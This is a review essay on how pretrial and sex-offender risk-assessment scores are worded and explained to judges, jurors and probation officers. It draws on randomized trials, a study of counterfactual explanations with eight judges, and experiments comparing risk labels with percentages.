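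The official wording has become milder. In the Laura and John Arnold Foundation's *Public Safety Assessment* (2016), higher scores meant "a greater level of risk" and the flag marked a defendant as "posing an elevated risk of violence". By 2020 the guide instead described lower scores as meaning a greater likelihood of success. "New criminal activity" had also become "new criminal arrest", which is more accurate because the tool counts arrests, not crimes. The 2022 guidance calls for courts to express scores as the likelihood of success. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's leaflet *Public Safety Assessment* illustrates this with a missed court score of 1 beside a "success rate" of 89%.

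Printing a rate next to each score helps a judge much more than changing the wording from failure to success. "63 in 100 people with this score came to court" and "37 in 100 missed court" give the same information, though readers may react to them differently. Either one explains what a score of 4 means, provided that the figure is local. In Bernalillo, the first number would be 70. The new wording also creates a small risk of misreading, because the report now describes success but a higher score still means a lower chance of it.

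Advice on the matrix has also changed, which matters more because it affects what the court recommends. Many early users treated the highest scores as a recommendation to detain, and Arnold Ventures' original presentation of the tool supported that use. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Best Practices in Pretrial Moving to a Release Conditions Matrix* (2021), a set of slides for Dane County, Wisconsin, tells courts to remove detention and money bail from the matrix. It also tells them to stop raising the recommended level because of the charge, and to avoid colours, especially orange and red.

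Bernalillo followed some of this advice in April 2023, when it changed the matrix's colours and renamed "Detain/Max Conditions" as the fourth level of monitoring. About 18% of the cases in the 2024 study fell under the old label. Supervision of these defendants stayed the same, so the change was almost entirely one of labelling. The new matrix no longer shows judges the word "detain" beside a group in which about 70% of defendants receive no new charge. Severson and Ferguson did not test whether detention decisions changed as a result.

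### Whether the report changed decisions

In a survey that Faddoul and colleagues cite, 80% of judges said the PSA always or often informed their decisions. In Bernalillo, judges imposed the recommended conditions in 79% of cases, stricter ones in 12% and looser ones in 9%. But judges might have chosen the same conditions without the report, so this agreement does not show that the PSA influenced their decisions.

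Comparing a court before and after it adopts the tool does not isolate the tool's effect either, because courts usually change other things at the same time. Yakima County, Washington, released 53% of defendants before adopting the PSA and 73% after, according to Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Pretrial Assessment Tools*. The county had also made other pretrial reforms, and any of them could have caused the increase.

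Dane County therefore took part in a randomized trial. The judge received the PSA report in a randomly chosen set of cases, so any difference between those cases and the rest could reasonably be attributed to the report. In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2023), Imai, Jiang, Greiner and colleagues analysed the first 1,891 cases and found that providing the report had little overall effect on judges' decisions or on what defendants did afterwards. There was only suggestive evidence that it made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for men with high scores.

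Ben-Michael, Greiner, Huang and colleagues, in *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (2025), later used the trial to test whether the report improved decisions, which it could do without changing the overall number of strict ones. They counted a decision to impose cash bail as correct if the defendant would otherwise have missed court or committed a new offence. The PSA's recommendations did not make judges detectably more accurate, and following them automatically would have done worse than leaving the decision to the judge.

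This is stronger evidence about real decisions than the 2013 Pennsylvania survey, because these judges were deciding actual cases. The results are similar. As was suggested in Pennsylvania, judges who already have the defendant's record may learn little from a score that summarizes it. Judges may also use a score when it supports their view and ignore it when it doesn't, a pattern explored in interviews in four large courts. In that case, the effect could be small on average but larger in particular cases.

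However, the trial compared the whole report with no report, so it did not test ways of explaining a score. It cannot show whether the nine facts, the scores, the flag or the recommendation made any difference separately, and it did not test a report that gave local outcome rates beside each score.

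## Explaining a model's reasoning: eight judges and the laboratory studies

In *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022), Yacoby, Green and colleagues tested counterfactual explanations of the PSA's recommendations with eight sitting judges who already used the tool. They gave each judge the ordinary report first and then added the explanations.

### How the researchers made the explanations

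The researchers used 500 anonymized cases from an Iowa county to invent defendants, all men charged with non-violent offences. Because there were only nine facts about each defendant, a computer could quickly try every combination of answers. For each man, the researchers kept the combinations that were possible, differed from his own in one answer, and led to a different recommendation.

A counterfactual explanation is a set of facts x′ that minimizes the distance d(x, x′) from the real facts x while giving a different output y′ from the tool f, so that f(x′) = y′. In this study, the distance was the number of changed answers, and at most one answer could change.

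One invented defendant, Jay McGrath, was 23 and charged with public intoxication. He had missed court at least twice in the past two years and had once served a jail or prison sentence. His recommendation was D, on a scale from A (release with no conditions) to F (no release). The table shows the four changes the judges saw. Its scores are calculated from the PSA's published weights, because the explanation included only the changed fact and the new recommendation.

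| Hypothetical change | Missed court score | New arrest score | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 4 | D: meeting every two weeks |
| One recent missed court date, not two or more | 4 | 3 | B: monthly phone call |
| No earlier sentence of incarceration | 5 | 3 | C: monthly meeting |
| Aged 21 or 22 | 5 | 5 | E: electronic monitoring or home detention |
| Another charge pending at arrest | 6 | 5 | F: no release |

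The last row shows a weakness of this format. A pending charge raises each of McGrath's scores by one point and changes the recommendation from fortnightly meetings to jail. Most of that change comes from the local decision matrix. A judge who saw only "D to F" could not tell how much of it came from the statistics and how much from policy.

### What the judges did with them

Four of the judges worked in a Mountain state and four in a Southwestern one, and they averaged 16 years on the bench. Each spent about an hour on a video call, thinking aloud through four or five cases. In each case, the judge chose a release condition using the report, saw the counterfactual explanation, and then chose again.

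All the judges had answered comprehension questions about the explanations beforehand, though half needed a second try at one question. But they almost always mistook the hypothetical changes for facts about the defendant. One judge, shown a hypothetical in which a man had missed one court date instead of two, said, "I see that he's only got one failure to appear." Judges who saw a hypothetical pending charge wanted to know what the charge was. The layout added to the confusion by putting changes that led to milder recommendations beside changes that led to stricter ones. Both could not be true of the same man, and one judge declared an "impasse".

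Yacoby and colleagues point out that a judge who made this mistake in a real case, and detained a defendant over a conviction that existed only in the explanation, would probably violate the defendant's right to due process.

When the researchers explained that nothing about the defendant had changed, the judges went back to their original decisions. One asked the question that became the paper's title. Another felt "even more firmly convinced" that the first decision had been right.

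The researchers deliberately did not tell the first four judges how they might use the explanations. For the other four, they added a live presentation with examples. For instance, a judge who thought McGrath had a good excuse for missing court dates could look up what the tool would have recommended with only one missed date. Nearly all of these judges could correctly explain the idea back. They then made the same mistake with the actual cases, and ignored the explanations after understanding them.

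One judge did describe two situations in which an explanation might matter. If changing one fact moved the recommendation by several steps, it would give this judge "some pause about the underlying math" and prompt questions about why the PSA was so sensitive. But the judge also said a jump from a monthly phone call to electronic monitoring would raise a worry that the original recommendation was too lenient. A very sensitive recommendation could just as easily be too strict, so a defendant would have reason to fear this use of the explanation. The judge could also imagine setting aside an old missed court date for someone who had since gone through treatment, and using the explanation to see what the tool would then recommend.

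In the interviews, one judge also asked how a young man with no record could score 2 for new arrest. His age adds two points. Counterfactual explanations could not answer this question, because a defendant like this already has the mildest recommendation. The explanation lists no change that would lower it and so leaves out his age, which means the judge needed to see the points.

### Is legal training the reason?

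Yacoby and colleagues suspect that legal training hindered the judges' use of the explanations. Lawyers learn to reason about hypotheticals, but mostly about what a person did. In a negligence case, for example, a court asks whether the victim would still have been hurt if the defendant had acted more carefully. The explanations instead hypothetically changed a defendant's criminal history, which he could no longer do anything about, to show how the tool worked. On this account, judges first looked for a real change in the defendant and, finding none, saw nothing to consider.

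This is plausible, but one of the paper's own examples counts against it. Courts in employment discrimination cases often ask whether a manager would have made the same decision about a worker of another race. That question changes a fixed fact about a person to learn how the manager decides, much as a counterfactual explanation does to show how a tool works. So judges can evidently reason this way when they are evaluating the decision-maker's conduct.

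A simpler explanation is that the judges gave the recommendation little weight. Several said they cared more about the charge and the defendant's record than about the scores. A judge who barely relies on a recommendation has little reason to study how easily it changes. But these accounts may understate the tool's influence, since some judges also said they deferred to it when the scores were very high or very low, or for the sake of consistency.

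The procedure may also have misled them. Asking someone the same question before and after giving them new material suggests that the material should change their answer.

The study had only eight judges, some recruited through others, and no comparison group. Eight judges are too few to rule out a minority who would respond differently. Even in a random sample, finding no such judges among eight would be compatible with a true share as high as 31%. The judges' consistent misreading is stronger evidence, because a design that confuses nearly everyone in a small sample will probably confuse many others.

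The invented cases also left out factual errors, which are where a counterfactual explanation is most useful. Every fact was true by definition, and no lawyer was there to dispute one. In a case like Glenn Rodríguez's, where the COMPAS assessment contained a wrong answer, the counterfactual could replace that answer with the correct one, and "it didn't happen" would no longer be a reason to ignore it.

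### Understanding, trust and well-placed reliance

An explanation can make people feel that they understand a tool, make them trust it more, or help them follow it when it is right and override it when it is wrong. It can have any one of these effects without the others, though people often treat them as a single benefit.

People's feeling that they understand an explanation is an unreliable sign that it has worked. Psychological research shows that people overestimate how well they understand complex things until they are asked to explain them. Drawing on this research, Chromik and colleagues (2021) argue that explanations of individual predictions can give non-technical users the same false sense of understanding. AIhub's *Are model explanations useful in practice* (2023) describes an example from outside the courts, in which participants matched research papers to suitable reviewers. Most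 of those who saw highlighted passages thought the highlights helped. The group was more confident in its choices but made worse ones.

Trust is a willingness to follow the tool, and whether more of it is good depends on the tool. It is harder to get officials to follow the tool when it is right and override it when it is wrong. Suppose a tool predicts correctly in 65 of 100 cases, about the accuracy of COMPAS in Broward County, and an official overrides it in 20 cases chosen no better than at random.

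| | Tool is right | Tool is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Official follows it | 52 | 28 |
| Official overrides it | 13 | 7 |

The official is right in 59 cases (52 + 7), six fewer than the tool alone. Researchers call the 28 cases overtrust and the 13 undertrust. To beat the tool with 20 overrides, the official would need at least 11 of them to correct the tool's mistakes.

If an explanation merely persuaded this official to stop overriding the tool, the number of correct predictions would rise from 59 to 65. An experimenter who measured only accuracy would call that a success, even though the official would be no better at spotting the tool's mistakes. The same explanation would do harm where the tool was usually wrong.

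### Laypeople predicting rearrest

Three experiments from 2019 to 2021 tested explanations on members of the public who predicted what real defendants had gone on to do. In the 2019 study *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen had 1,156 people estimate the chance that defendants would be rearrested or miss court before trial. Each person judged 40 defendants. Some saw no prediction from a tool, some saw its prediction as a percentage, and some saw the percentage with a list of the facts that had notably raised or lowered it.

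Each estimate earned 1 − (estimate − outcome)² points, where the outcome was 1 if the defendant failed and 0 if not. An estimate of 30% earned 0.91 points if the defendant did not fail and 0.51 if the defendant did.

| Who made the prediction | Average score |
|---|---|
| People without the tool | 0.750 |
| People who saw the tool's percentage | 0.774 |
| People who made their own estimate first, then saw the percentage and could revise | 0.782 |
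| The tool alone | 0.803 |

Seeing the percentage made people more accurate, but adding the list of facts brought no detectable further gain. The list also did not lead people to rely on the tool in the right cases. Whether people saw the percentage with the list or the percentage alone, the tool influenced them less on the predictions that turned out better, so the list at least did not correct this problem.

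Green and Chen ran the same experiment with 732 people predicting whether borrowers would repay loans. People given explanations did rely on the tool more when its predictions were better. This was the only favourable result in ten such tests, so it is weak evidence, but it suggests that explanations may not work equally well for every task.

About 32% of the defendants in the experiment had failed, so under its scoring rule a participant who answered "30%" every time would have scored about 0.781 on average. That is better than participants did when they saw the tool's percentage for each defendant, and about as good as the best group did. Giving the same answer for everyone would be useless for deciding whom to release, but its score suggests that much of the participants' error came from misjudging how common failure was. A printed outcome rate would correct that error, while a list of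 risk factors does not.

*Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (Liu, Lai and Tan, 2021) tested more elaborate explanations. In one version, participants saw the tool's prediction and the facts about the defendant, each coloured to show which way it pushed the prediction. In another, they could also generate their own counterfactual explanations by editing the defendant's profile with sliders and menus, for example making him older or removing a prior arrest, and seeing whether the prediction changed. The researchers recruited 1,296 people for each of two sets of defendants.

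They also tested tools on people unlike those in the training data, as can happen when a county adopts a tool built elsewhere. They built their tools using only defendants in their mid-twenties or older, then collected predictions about younger defendants too. On one set of defendants, the tool was right 68% of the time for the older group and 55% for the younger group, where guessing would have been right 50% of the time. People working alone were right 61% and 56% of the time.

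If explanations helped people spot a failing tool, the effect should have appeared with the younger defendants. Participants agreed with the tool less often in those cases, including when it was wrong. But people with explanations did not reliably beat the tool in any version, and for the older defendants they did worse than the tool in every version.

The editable profile made people more likely to call the assistance useful but did not improve their predictions. Those who used it were more likely to name age and race as important, and less likely to name the facts that were the best predictors. They also made more mistakes when they disagreed with the tool. Liu and colleagues suggest that exploring the tool may have reinforced people's existing biases.

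Interviews with 15 students and others in a pilot study show how an explanation can lead someone to override a tool wrongly. The tool associated a violent charge with keeping the terms of release, and one participant thought this had to be backwards. The researchers suggest that people facing serious charges may have more to lose by misbehaving. The explanation gave no reason for the pattern, so the participant relied on intuition. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, treat this clash between intuition and the tool's pattern as central to whether people override a tool. They add that earlier experiments had found no consistent benefit from explanations, and some signs that people rely on the tool more when it is wrong.

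Wang and Yin (2021), in *Are Explanations Helpful?*, compared four kinds of explanation with no explanation. Their 782 participants each made 32 predictions about reoffending, first alone and then again after seeing the tool's prediction. Another 561 people followed the same procedure to predict the main tree species in patches of forest, which most people know less about.

In the forest task, many of the explanations achieved none of the researchers' goals: better understanding, awareness of the tool's uncertainty, and well-placed trust. In the reoffending task, the most successful kind showed how much each fact had contributed to the prediction. *Are Explanations Helpful?* reports that counterfactual explanations did not seem to improve well-placed trust, although many researchers consider them closest to how people explain their own decisions.

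Members of the public, most of whom presumably never studied law, also gained little from counterfactual explanations. This is further reason to doubt that legal training explains the judges' indifference, though it may still explain why they mistook the hypothetical changes for facts.

### Showing the whole formula

The study closest to "Show me the math" is *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018). Participants predicted the sale prices of New York apartments with help from a statistical model. Some saw the model's formula with every weight, and others saw only its prediction. The model used either two facts about the apartment or eight. Everyone saw the same apartments and the same predicted prices, so any difference between groups came from what they saw of the model. The study's four experiments had 3,800 participants in all.

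People who saw the two-fact model with its formula were best at working out what the model would predict, so by that measure their understanding was real. But they followed the model no more closely than people who saw the eight-fact model without its formula, even though following it would have made their own predictions more accurate.

The model's prices were far too high for two odd apartments that had more bathrooms than bedrooms. Surprisingly, people who could see the formula were less likely to correct these prices. The researchers suspected that the formula had distracted them from the apartments. In the last experiment, they told some participants that the apartment was unusual, and the difference between people with and without the formula almost disappeared.

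The full formula with eight facts did worst on several measures, and the PSA uses nine. The comparison is limited because the PSA's weights are small whole numbers and judges see the same form every week. Still, a judge adding up points could miss the fact that makes a case unusual, such as a court date missed during a hospital stay. A note pointing out unusual facts might help more than showing the weights.

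People also corrected the odd prices better in an experiment that had them make their own prediction before seeing the model's. Green and Chen likewise found that predictions were most accurate when people made an estimate first. In their study, when the tool's percentage was higher than people's own estimates tended to be, participants who saw it straight away moved about halfway towards it for black defendants but only an eighth of the way for white ones. Estimating first cut that gap by about four-fifths. The point at which people see the score may therefore matter at least as much as the explanation, and a court can change it without the vendor's help.

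### How far these results apply in court

*In Search of Verifiability* (2023) reviews experiments on tasks ranging from estimating income to estimating the fat content of food, and concludes that explanations rarely help people and AI together do better than either one alone. Judges might differ from the participants in such studies for several reasons.

The most important difference is that participants in the rearrest experiments saw little beyond the facts the tool had already used. An explanation could tell them that a missed court date had raised the score, but they couldn't ask why the defendant missed it, as a judge can. If explanations are useful mainly for prompting such questions, an experiment with no one to answer them will show no benefit.

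Experimenters may also ask participants to predict reoffending without telling them how common it is. *minimum criteria for studies evaluating human decision making* (2024), a post on a statistics blog, criticizes studies that do this. Participants then have to guess the rate, and the researcher may mistake a bad guess for bad reasoning.

Judges know more about missed court dates than the public does, which should make them better at spotting odd cases. But they rarely learn how their decisions turned out, and a judge who detains someone never learns what that person would have done if released. Judges may therefore learn little from experience about when a tool is wrong.

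All of these experiments also predate tools that can discuss a case in plain language. A language model could answer a judge's question about one disputed fact, instead of listing changes the judge didn't ask about. Yacoby and colleagues suggested a similar system that judges could query themselves. It might prevent the confusion they saw, because a judge who has just asked "What if this missed date didn't count?" knows that the answer is hypothetical. But a fluent answer could also increase judges' trust without helping them tell when that trust is warranted.

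More recent evidence from judges does not settle which explanation of a risk score works best. The randomized trial in Utah that Imai and colleagues analysed in 2026 compares judges alone, judges with the PSA, and the PSA alone. It can show whether the tool improves decisions, but it does not compare ways of explaining the tool.

### Justification in place of explanation

One response to these disappointing results is to give reasons for the decision instead of explaining how the score was produced. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026) argues for this in the case of loan applicants in the European Union. An EU directive on consumer credit entitles them to a clear explanation when a lender uses automated processing to assess them. Górski thinks a list of weights may technically satisfy such a rule without helping the applicant act or object.

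The argument rests on an old distinction in the philosophy of science between how someone reaches a conclusion and how they defend it. People expect a judge to give the facts, the relevant law and an argument connecting them, not an account of their brain activity or passing thoughts during the hearing. A court that relies on an expert also can't just say that the expert has decided. By analogy, a bank should have to say which information it used, why that information is relevant, and how it led to the refusal.

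Górski also cites experiments in which lawyers saw a text with marks on the passages that had most influenced an AI system's classification. The lawyers were unsure how to interpret the marks, because lawyers work with facts, evidence and arguments. Yacoby and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about judges, and recommend explanations that match how users already reason.

The argument applies only partly to criminal courts. A loan applicant receives a decision, but a judge receives a score, still has to decide, and owes the defendant a justification. A tool that gave the judge ready-made reasons might save work, but it could also make it easier to adopt the recommendation without thinking.

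The Rodríguez case suggests a stronger reply: a decision can have a respectable justification and still rest on a mistake. A parole board can say that it is refusing release because it takes prison misconduct seriously and the prisoner has a high score for it. That sounds reasonable, but Rodríguez's score came from a wrong answer. A justification alone would not have let him tell how much that answer had mattered.

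This danger grows if a language model writes the reasons. Górski suggests that such models could draft justifications, but concedes that the results may only seem convincing and may contain false statements. Górski's proposed safeguard is a set of logical rules that capture how the scoring system works, which would bring back the technical explanation as a check on the text. A fair test would include cases where the score is wrong and measure how often judges notice.

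Górski's argument is also weaker for the PSA's scores than for a complex credit model, because the points fully account for the scores. It is stronger for the decision matrix, because judges learned from the counterfactual explanation that McGrath would have needed only a monthly phone call with one fewer missed court date, but not why two missed dates should mean a meeting every two weeks.

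## Labels or percentages: experiments with jurors, judges and probation officers

Some of the judges Dasha Pruss interviewed in Pennsylvania wanted the form to say "high, moderate, or low". Psychologists have compared labels like these with numbers in several experiments, often using the Static-99R. This tool estimates how likely a man with a record of sexual offending is to offend sexually again. It scores ten facts, mostly about his age and criminal history, and the total runs from −3 to 12.

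An expert can report that total to a court as a risk category, a relative risk (a comparison with the typical sex offender) or an outcome rate. The table shows how Varela, Boccaccini and colleagues worded each format in a 2014 experiment. Palo Alto University's *Communication Format Influences Perceptions of Offender Risk* summarizes the experiment.

| Format | Score of 1 | Score of 6 |
|---|---|---|
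| Risk category | Low | High |
| Relative risk | Three fourths of the typical sex offender's rate | 2.91 times the typical sex offender's rate |
| Outcome rate | 9.4% rearrested for a sexual offence within five years | 31.2% rearrested for a sexual offence within five years |

The 211 participants had reported for jury duty. Each read a tutorial on the tool and a description of an offender and his crimes. The description included one of the six messages, so about 35 people saw each message.

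People who saw a label rated the man with a score of 6 as riskier than the man with a score of 1, but people who saw a relative risk or an outcome rate rated the two men about the same. For the score of 6, the label "High" also produced higher ratings than either kind of number. For the score of 1, the label "Low" produced the lowest ratings, though that difference could easily be due to chance.

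Most participants had made up their minds about sex offenders before they reached the score. Whatever message they read, 95% said the man would commit another sexual offence within five years, while a review of past research put the actual rate of sexual reoffending at about 11.5%. People who expect nearly every sex offender to reoffend may disregard an estimate whether it is 9.4% or 31.2%.

Relative risk was easy to misread. Almost 80% of the people who read that a man was "three fourths" as likely to reoffend as the typical offender said he was more likely to reoffend than other offenders. Poor numeracy may be part of the reason, but the format also leaves out the typical offender's rate, which is the number readers need most. In routine groups of offenders, the rates for scores of 1 and 6 are 3.8% and 14.7%, which implies a rate of about 5% for the typical man. A participant who assumed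 that the typical rate was above 34% could not make sense of "2.91 times", because the man's rate would exceed 100%.

These routine rates are less than half those in the experiment, which came from a higher-risk comparison group. The tool's workbook recommends the routine group for most evaluations. Two experts using different comparison groups could give a court 31.2% and 14.7% for the same man with the same score, so a percentage also needs some explanation.

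### Verdicts and estimates

*Risk assessment communication difficulties* (Krauss, Cook and Klapatch, 2018) reports an experiment in which mock jurors decided whether to commit a man as a "sexually violent predator", a status that lets some US states confine people after they have served their sentences. The jurors saw his Static-99R risk, set at one of four levels, as either a label or a number. Higher risk led to more commitments only among those who saw labels. Even they did not distinguish all four levels, and seemed to treat the risk as either "low" or "high". Participants in general overestimated the chance of reoffending, especially when the risk was labelled high.

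Jurors may have understood the labels better than the numbers and so used the evidence as they should. Or they may have taken "high risk" as an expert's advice to commit the man, which would be worrying. The numbers contained no such advice, but jurors who saw them committed high-risk and low-risk men at similar rates, which is hard to defend if risk is the main question at the hearing.

Batastini and colleagues found an advantage in using numbers. In their study, 155 former jurors listened to an expert describe a defendant's risk of violence. Palo Alto University's *Fairness, objectivity, and probability* describes the six versions of the testimony. One gave only a category, "medium", and another gave only a plan for managing the risk. Two gave a probability, either alone or with a bar chart and an example from medicine. The last two combined the category, the probability and the plan, with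 or without the chart and example.

When the question covered the same seven or ten years as the expert's number, people who heard only the category or only the plan severely overestimated the chance of violence, while those who heard a number mostly gave estimates close to it. The format made no difference when the researchers asked about violence over an indefinite period, and every group overestimated.

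Differences in how the teams measured risk probably explain some of the disagreement. Participants who have just heard a percentage for the next seven years only have to remember it when asked for one. Those who have just read "High" can likewise repeat it when asked to rate the level of risk. The verdicts in the 2018 study are better evidence that labels affect what jurors do, because neither format supplied a verdict. Batastini and colleagues found no effect of format on sentencing or release, but they told every participant that the defendant was medium risk, so they couldn't test whether decisions changed with the level of risk.

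### What officials take a label to mean

Fewer researchers have studied judges and probation officers than jurors, though judges and probation officers see risk scores far more often. *The Communication of Risk to Legal Decision-Makers* (2024), a handbook chapter, notes that few studies have examined how judges, juries and other legal decision-makers interpret risk.

In one of the most useful experiments, McPhee, Heilbrun and colleagues (*What's Risk Got to Do With It*, 2023) surveyed 309 people who work in American juvenile courts, about 79% of them probation officers and 15% judges or magistrates. Everyone read a file about Michael, a 15-year-old arrested for the first time, for simple assault. The file listed his risk as low, moderate, high or very high, chosen at random, and participants estimated the probability that he would commit another crime in the following year. Later they answered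 the same question about an unnamed youth at each risk level.

| Label | Average estimate for Michael | Range of estimates for Michael | Unnamed youth, any crime | Unnamed youth, violent crime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 17% | 0–50% | 18% | 11% |
| Moderate | 37% | 5–80% | 37% | 25% |
| High | 51% | 0–81% | 61% | 43% |
| Very high | 55% | 30–91% | 73% | 57% |

The average estimates rose from "low" to "high", but individual answers varied widely. One official thought "low" meant a 50% chance of another crime, and another thought "high" meant no chance at all. Nobody can check these estimates for accuracy, because researchers have not published outcome rates for each level of the juvenile tools. But estimates for "moderate" were as far apart as 5% and 80%, so they cannot all be right.

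Officials also interpreted the same label differently from case to case. They took "high" to mean 51% for Michael and 61% for an unnamed youth, perhaps because it was Michael's first arrest. Adjusting for his clean record is reasonable if the tool left it out, but if the tool had already included it, the officials counted it twice. Officials who see only the label can't tell whether the tool included it.

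A label also doesn't make clear what the person is at risk of doing. When McPhee and colleagues asked how likely Michael was to violate his probation, the average answers were 17%, 36%, 49% and 49%. These were almost the same as the averages for committing a crime, even though a youth can violate probation by missing a day of school.

Thirty-three officials said their local tool's reports gave the likelihood of reoffending, but 18 of them worked in states whose tools have no such data. McPhee and colleagues suspect that these 18 were reading percentile ranks as probabilities. A youth at the 80th percentile scored higher than 80% of the comparison group but could have a 30% chance of reoffending.

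### Why the estimates mattered more than the labels

After giving their estimates, the officials learned that Michael had tested positive for marijuana while on probation. They then said how likely they would be to send him to a residential facility, or to recommend it. The label had no detectable direct effect on their answers, but their own estimates of Michael's risk predicted those answers.

In McPhee and colleagues' explanation, an official first turns the label into a rough probability and then acts on that probability. In their statistical model, which merges "high" and "very high", moving up one category raised the estimate by 18.5 percentage points. Each extra point in the estimate went with an increase of 0.19 points in the likelihood of placement. Multiplying the two gives an increase of about 3.5 points in the likelihood of placement per category.

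Suppose two officials both read "moderate", but one estimates about 20%, a standard deviation below the average, and the other about 55%, a standard deviation above it. This 35-point gap corresponds to a difference of almost 7 points in the likelihood of placement. By this model, Michael's chance of confinement depends more on which of these two officials gets his file than on whether he is labeled "moderate" or "high".

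The second step, from estimate to decision, is less certain than the first, because the researchers assigned the labels at random but each official made their own estimate. A strict official might be both pessimistic about Michael and quick to confine him, without the estimate causing the decision. The estimates also explained only about 4% of the variation in the placement answers. Most officials preferred treatment or a warning for marijuana use and put the likelihood of revoking Michael's probation at 10.5% on average, so there was little variation to explain, and a more serious violation would have been a better test.

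Labels may also be less memorable than their supporters assume. McPhee and colleagues excluded 123 people, nearly a quarter of the original respondents, because they failed or skipped a question about which risk level they had read. Some of them were probably rushing through the online survey.

### Judges with and without a risk rating

For *What are Judges' Views of Risk Assessments*, Jonnson and Viljoen (2020), who work at a Canadian university, surveyed 170 judges. Nearly all were American, and only three practised in Canada. In the experiment, 139 judges read about Steve, an adolescent who had pleaded guilty to theft. Some versions described many problems, such as truancy and suspected gang ties, and others described few. Half the versions also said that a well-supported tool had rated him high or low risk, in line with the description. The table shows the share of judges who recommended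 each response.

| Steve's file and the recommendation | No rating | With a rating |
|---|---|---|
| Many problems: residential or secure placement | 49% | 56% |
| Many problems: intensive programme | 79% | 96% |
| Few problems: residential or secure placement | 3% | 0% |
| Few problems: intensive programme | 16% | 12% |

The rating had no significant effect on where judges wanted to place Steve. It seemed to make them more likely to choose an intensive programme when he had many problems, although the key statistical test fell just short of significance. The judges also agreed more about his programme when they saw the "high" rating, and that effect was clearer. This gives some support to the claim that categories make decisions more consistent.

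Jonnson and Viljoen found no evidence for critics' fear that a "high risk" label makes a young person look beyond help. Judges who saw the label were no more likely to think that Steve would be a lifelong criminal, and no less likely to think that he could change.

Steve's rating always matched his file, though, so the judges learned little from it that they couldn't work out for themselves. The officials in the 2013 Pennsylvania survey may have found their scores redundant for the same reason. A label can help or mislead more when it contradicts the rest of the file. No judge saw a percentage, so the study cannot show whether one would have worked as well as a label.

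The judges' comments suggest that a label would not satisfy all of them. Their most common concern was whether the tools were valid. One complained of having to "blindly rely" on the assessor's science with no idea how the tool worked. This complaint is similar to the request for the math that Pruss heard.

*Impact of risk assessment on judges' fairness in sentencing relatively poor defendants* (Skeem, Scurich and Monahan, 2020) reports a larger experiment, in which 340 judges sentenced a defendant to probation, jail or prison. The researchers varied whether he was poor or relatively affluent, and whether the file included risk information. The risk information made judges less likely to lock up the affluent man and more likely to lock up the poor one.

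They suggest that poverty can make a person seem to a judge both less to blame for a past crime and more likely to commit another. Risk information may draw the judge's attention to the likelihood of another crime. The experiment compared risk information with none, so it can't show whether labels or percentages are better. It suggests that the same risk information can have different effects on different defendants, even if everyone understands it.

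### "2 out of 10" or "20%"

Small changes in how a risk is worded can also affect how dangerous someone seems. Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor (2000), in *Violence Risk Assessment and Risk Communication*, sent case summaries of psychiatric patients to members of a professional association for forensic psychiatry, and 409 replied. The clinicians saw a patient as much more dangerous when the risk was given as "2 out of 10" than when it was given as "20%". Slovic and colleagues think "2 out of 10" brings more frightening images to mind, presumably because readers picture two people committing violence.

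The clinicians also gave lower probabilities when the answer scale had more options at the low end. An official's estimate therefore depends partly on the form used to collect it, which is one more reason not to take the exact percentages in these studies too seriously.

In *Communicating Violence Risk* (2002), a follow-up with 226 clinical psychologists, stating the risk as "20 out of 100" again led to more cautious decisions than stating it as "20%". A vivid description of the violence also made decisions more cautious. But both effects appeared only among psychologists who worked in forensic facilities, so professional experience evidently did not prevent them.

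A court can also print the chance of no violence instead of the chance of violence, as the PSA's developers did when they began to describe scores in terms of success. None of the experiments above compared the two versions.

### Scurich's case against categories

In *The case against categorical risk estimates* (2018), Scurich argues that experts should stop describing risk in categories, even though some of the most widely used tools, including the Static-99, require them. Part of the argument is the empirical claim that there is no consensus about how much risk counts as "high", which is strongly supported by the range of answers juvenile court staff gave five years later. Scurich adds that sorting scores into categories does not make them better at predicting. This is true but a weaker objection, since most people who defend categories do so because they are easy to use.

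Scurich also thinks that the jury, not a scientist, should make the value judgment involved in setting a cut-off. At a commitment hearing, jurors have to decide whether a man is dangerous enough to confine, and an expert who calls him "high risk" has largely answered that question for them. Scurich compares this to the old practice of testifying that someone was or was not "dangerous", which the profession has since denounced. On this view, a tool with three categories only adds one more option to that practice.

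The finding that labels affected verdicts but numbers did not fits this worry, since we would expect that result if jurors took the labels as recommendations. The objection is weaker when a legislature or a local committee sets the cut-offs in public, as with a decision matrix, because someone accountable has then made the value judgment and a judge can find out who.

The simplest argument for categories is that judges and practitioners prefer them, which Scurich concedes. Blais, Babchishin and Hanson (2021), in *Improving Our Risk Communication*, call the preference overwhelming but add that there is little agreement on what the categories mean. People can prefer a format because it feels clear, and McPhee's officials presumably felt that they knew what "moderate" meant. Not everyone wants a label, either. In a Canadian thesis, *The role of risk assessment in pre-sentence reports*, judges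 and probation officers strongly supported including information about risk but said they preferred a narrative assessment.

A better reply is that people misread numbers too, as the "three fourths" example shows. Scurich answers that the flaws of other formats do not justify continuing with a bad one. But a court has to choose some format, so the flaws of the alternatives matter. If jurors who see percentages treat a score of 1 and a score of 6 alike, labels that separate the two could be the better choice, even if they exaggerate the higher risk.

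### Can standard levels fix the meaning?

The most constructive reply is to keep the categories and define them. In 2017, Hanson and colleagues proposed a five-level system in which each level corresponds to a range of rates for any reoffending within two years. Developers then adapted the system to the Static-99R, which predicts only sexual reoffending.

| Level | Any reoffending within two years, original system | Static-99R score | Static-99R name |
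|---|---|---|---|
| I | Under 5% | −3 or −2 | Very low |
| II | 5–30% | −1 or 0 | Below average |
| III | 30–49% | 1 to 3 | Average |
| IV | 50–84% | 4 or 5 (IVa), 6 or more (IVb) | Above average, well above average |
| V | 85% or more | Not used | – |

A fixed range would remove much of the guesswork, because an official who knows that level III means 30 to 49% has no reason to estimate 5% or 80%. But the definition has already begun to shift. On the Static-99R, a man with a score of 1 is at level III, yet his chance of a new sexual offence within five years is 3.8% by the routine figures. The developers also had to drop level V because they could find no group of men who were virtually certain to offend sexually again.

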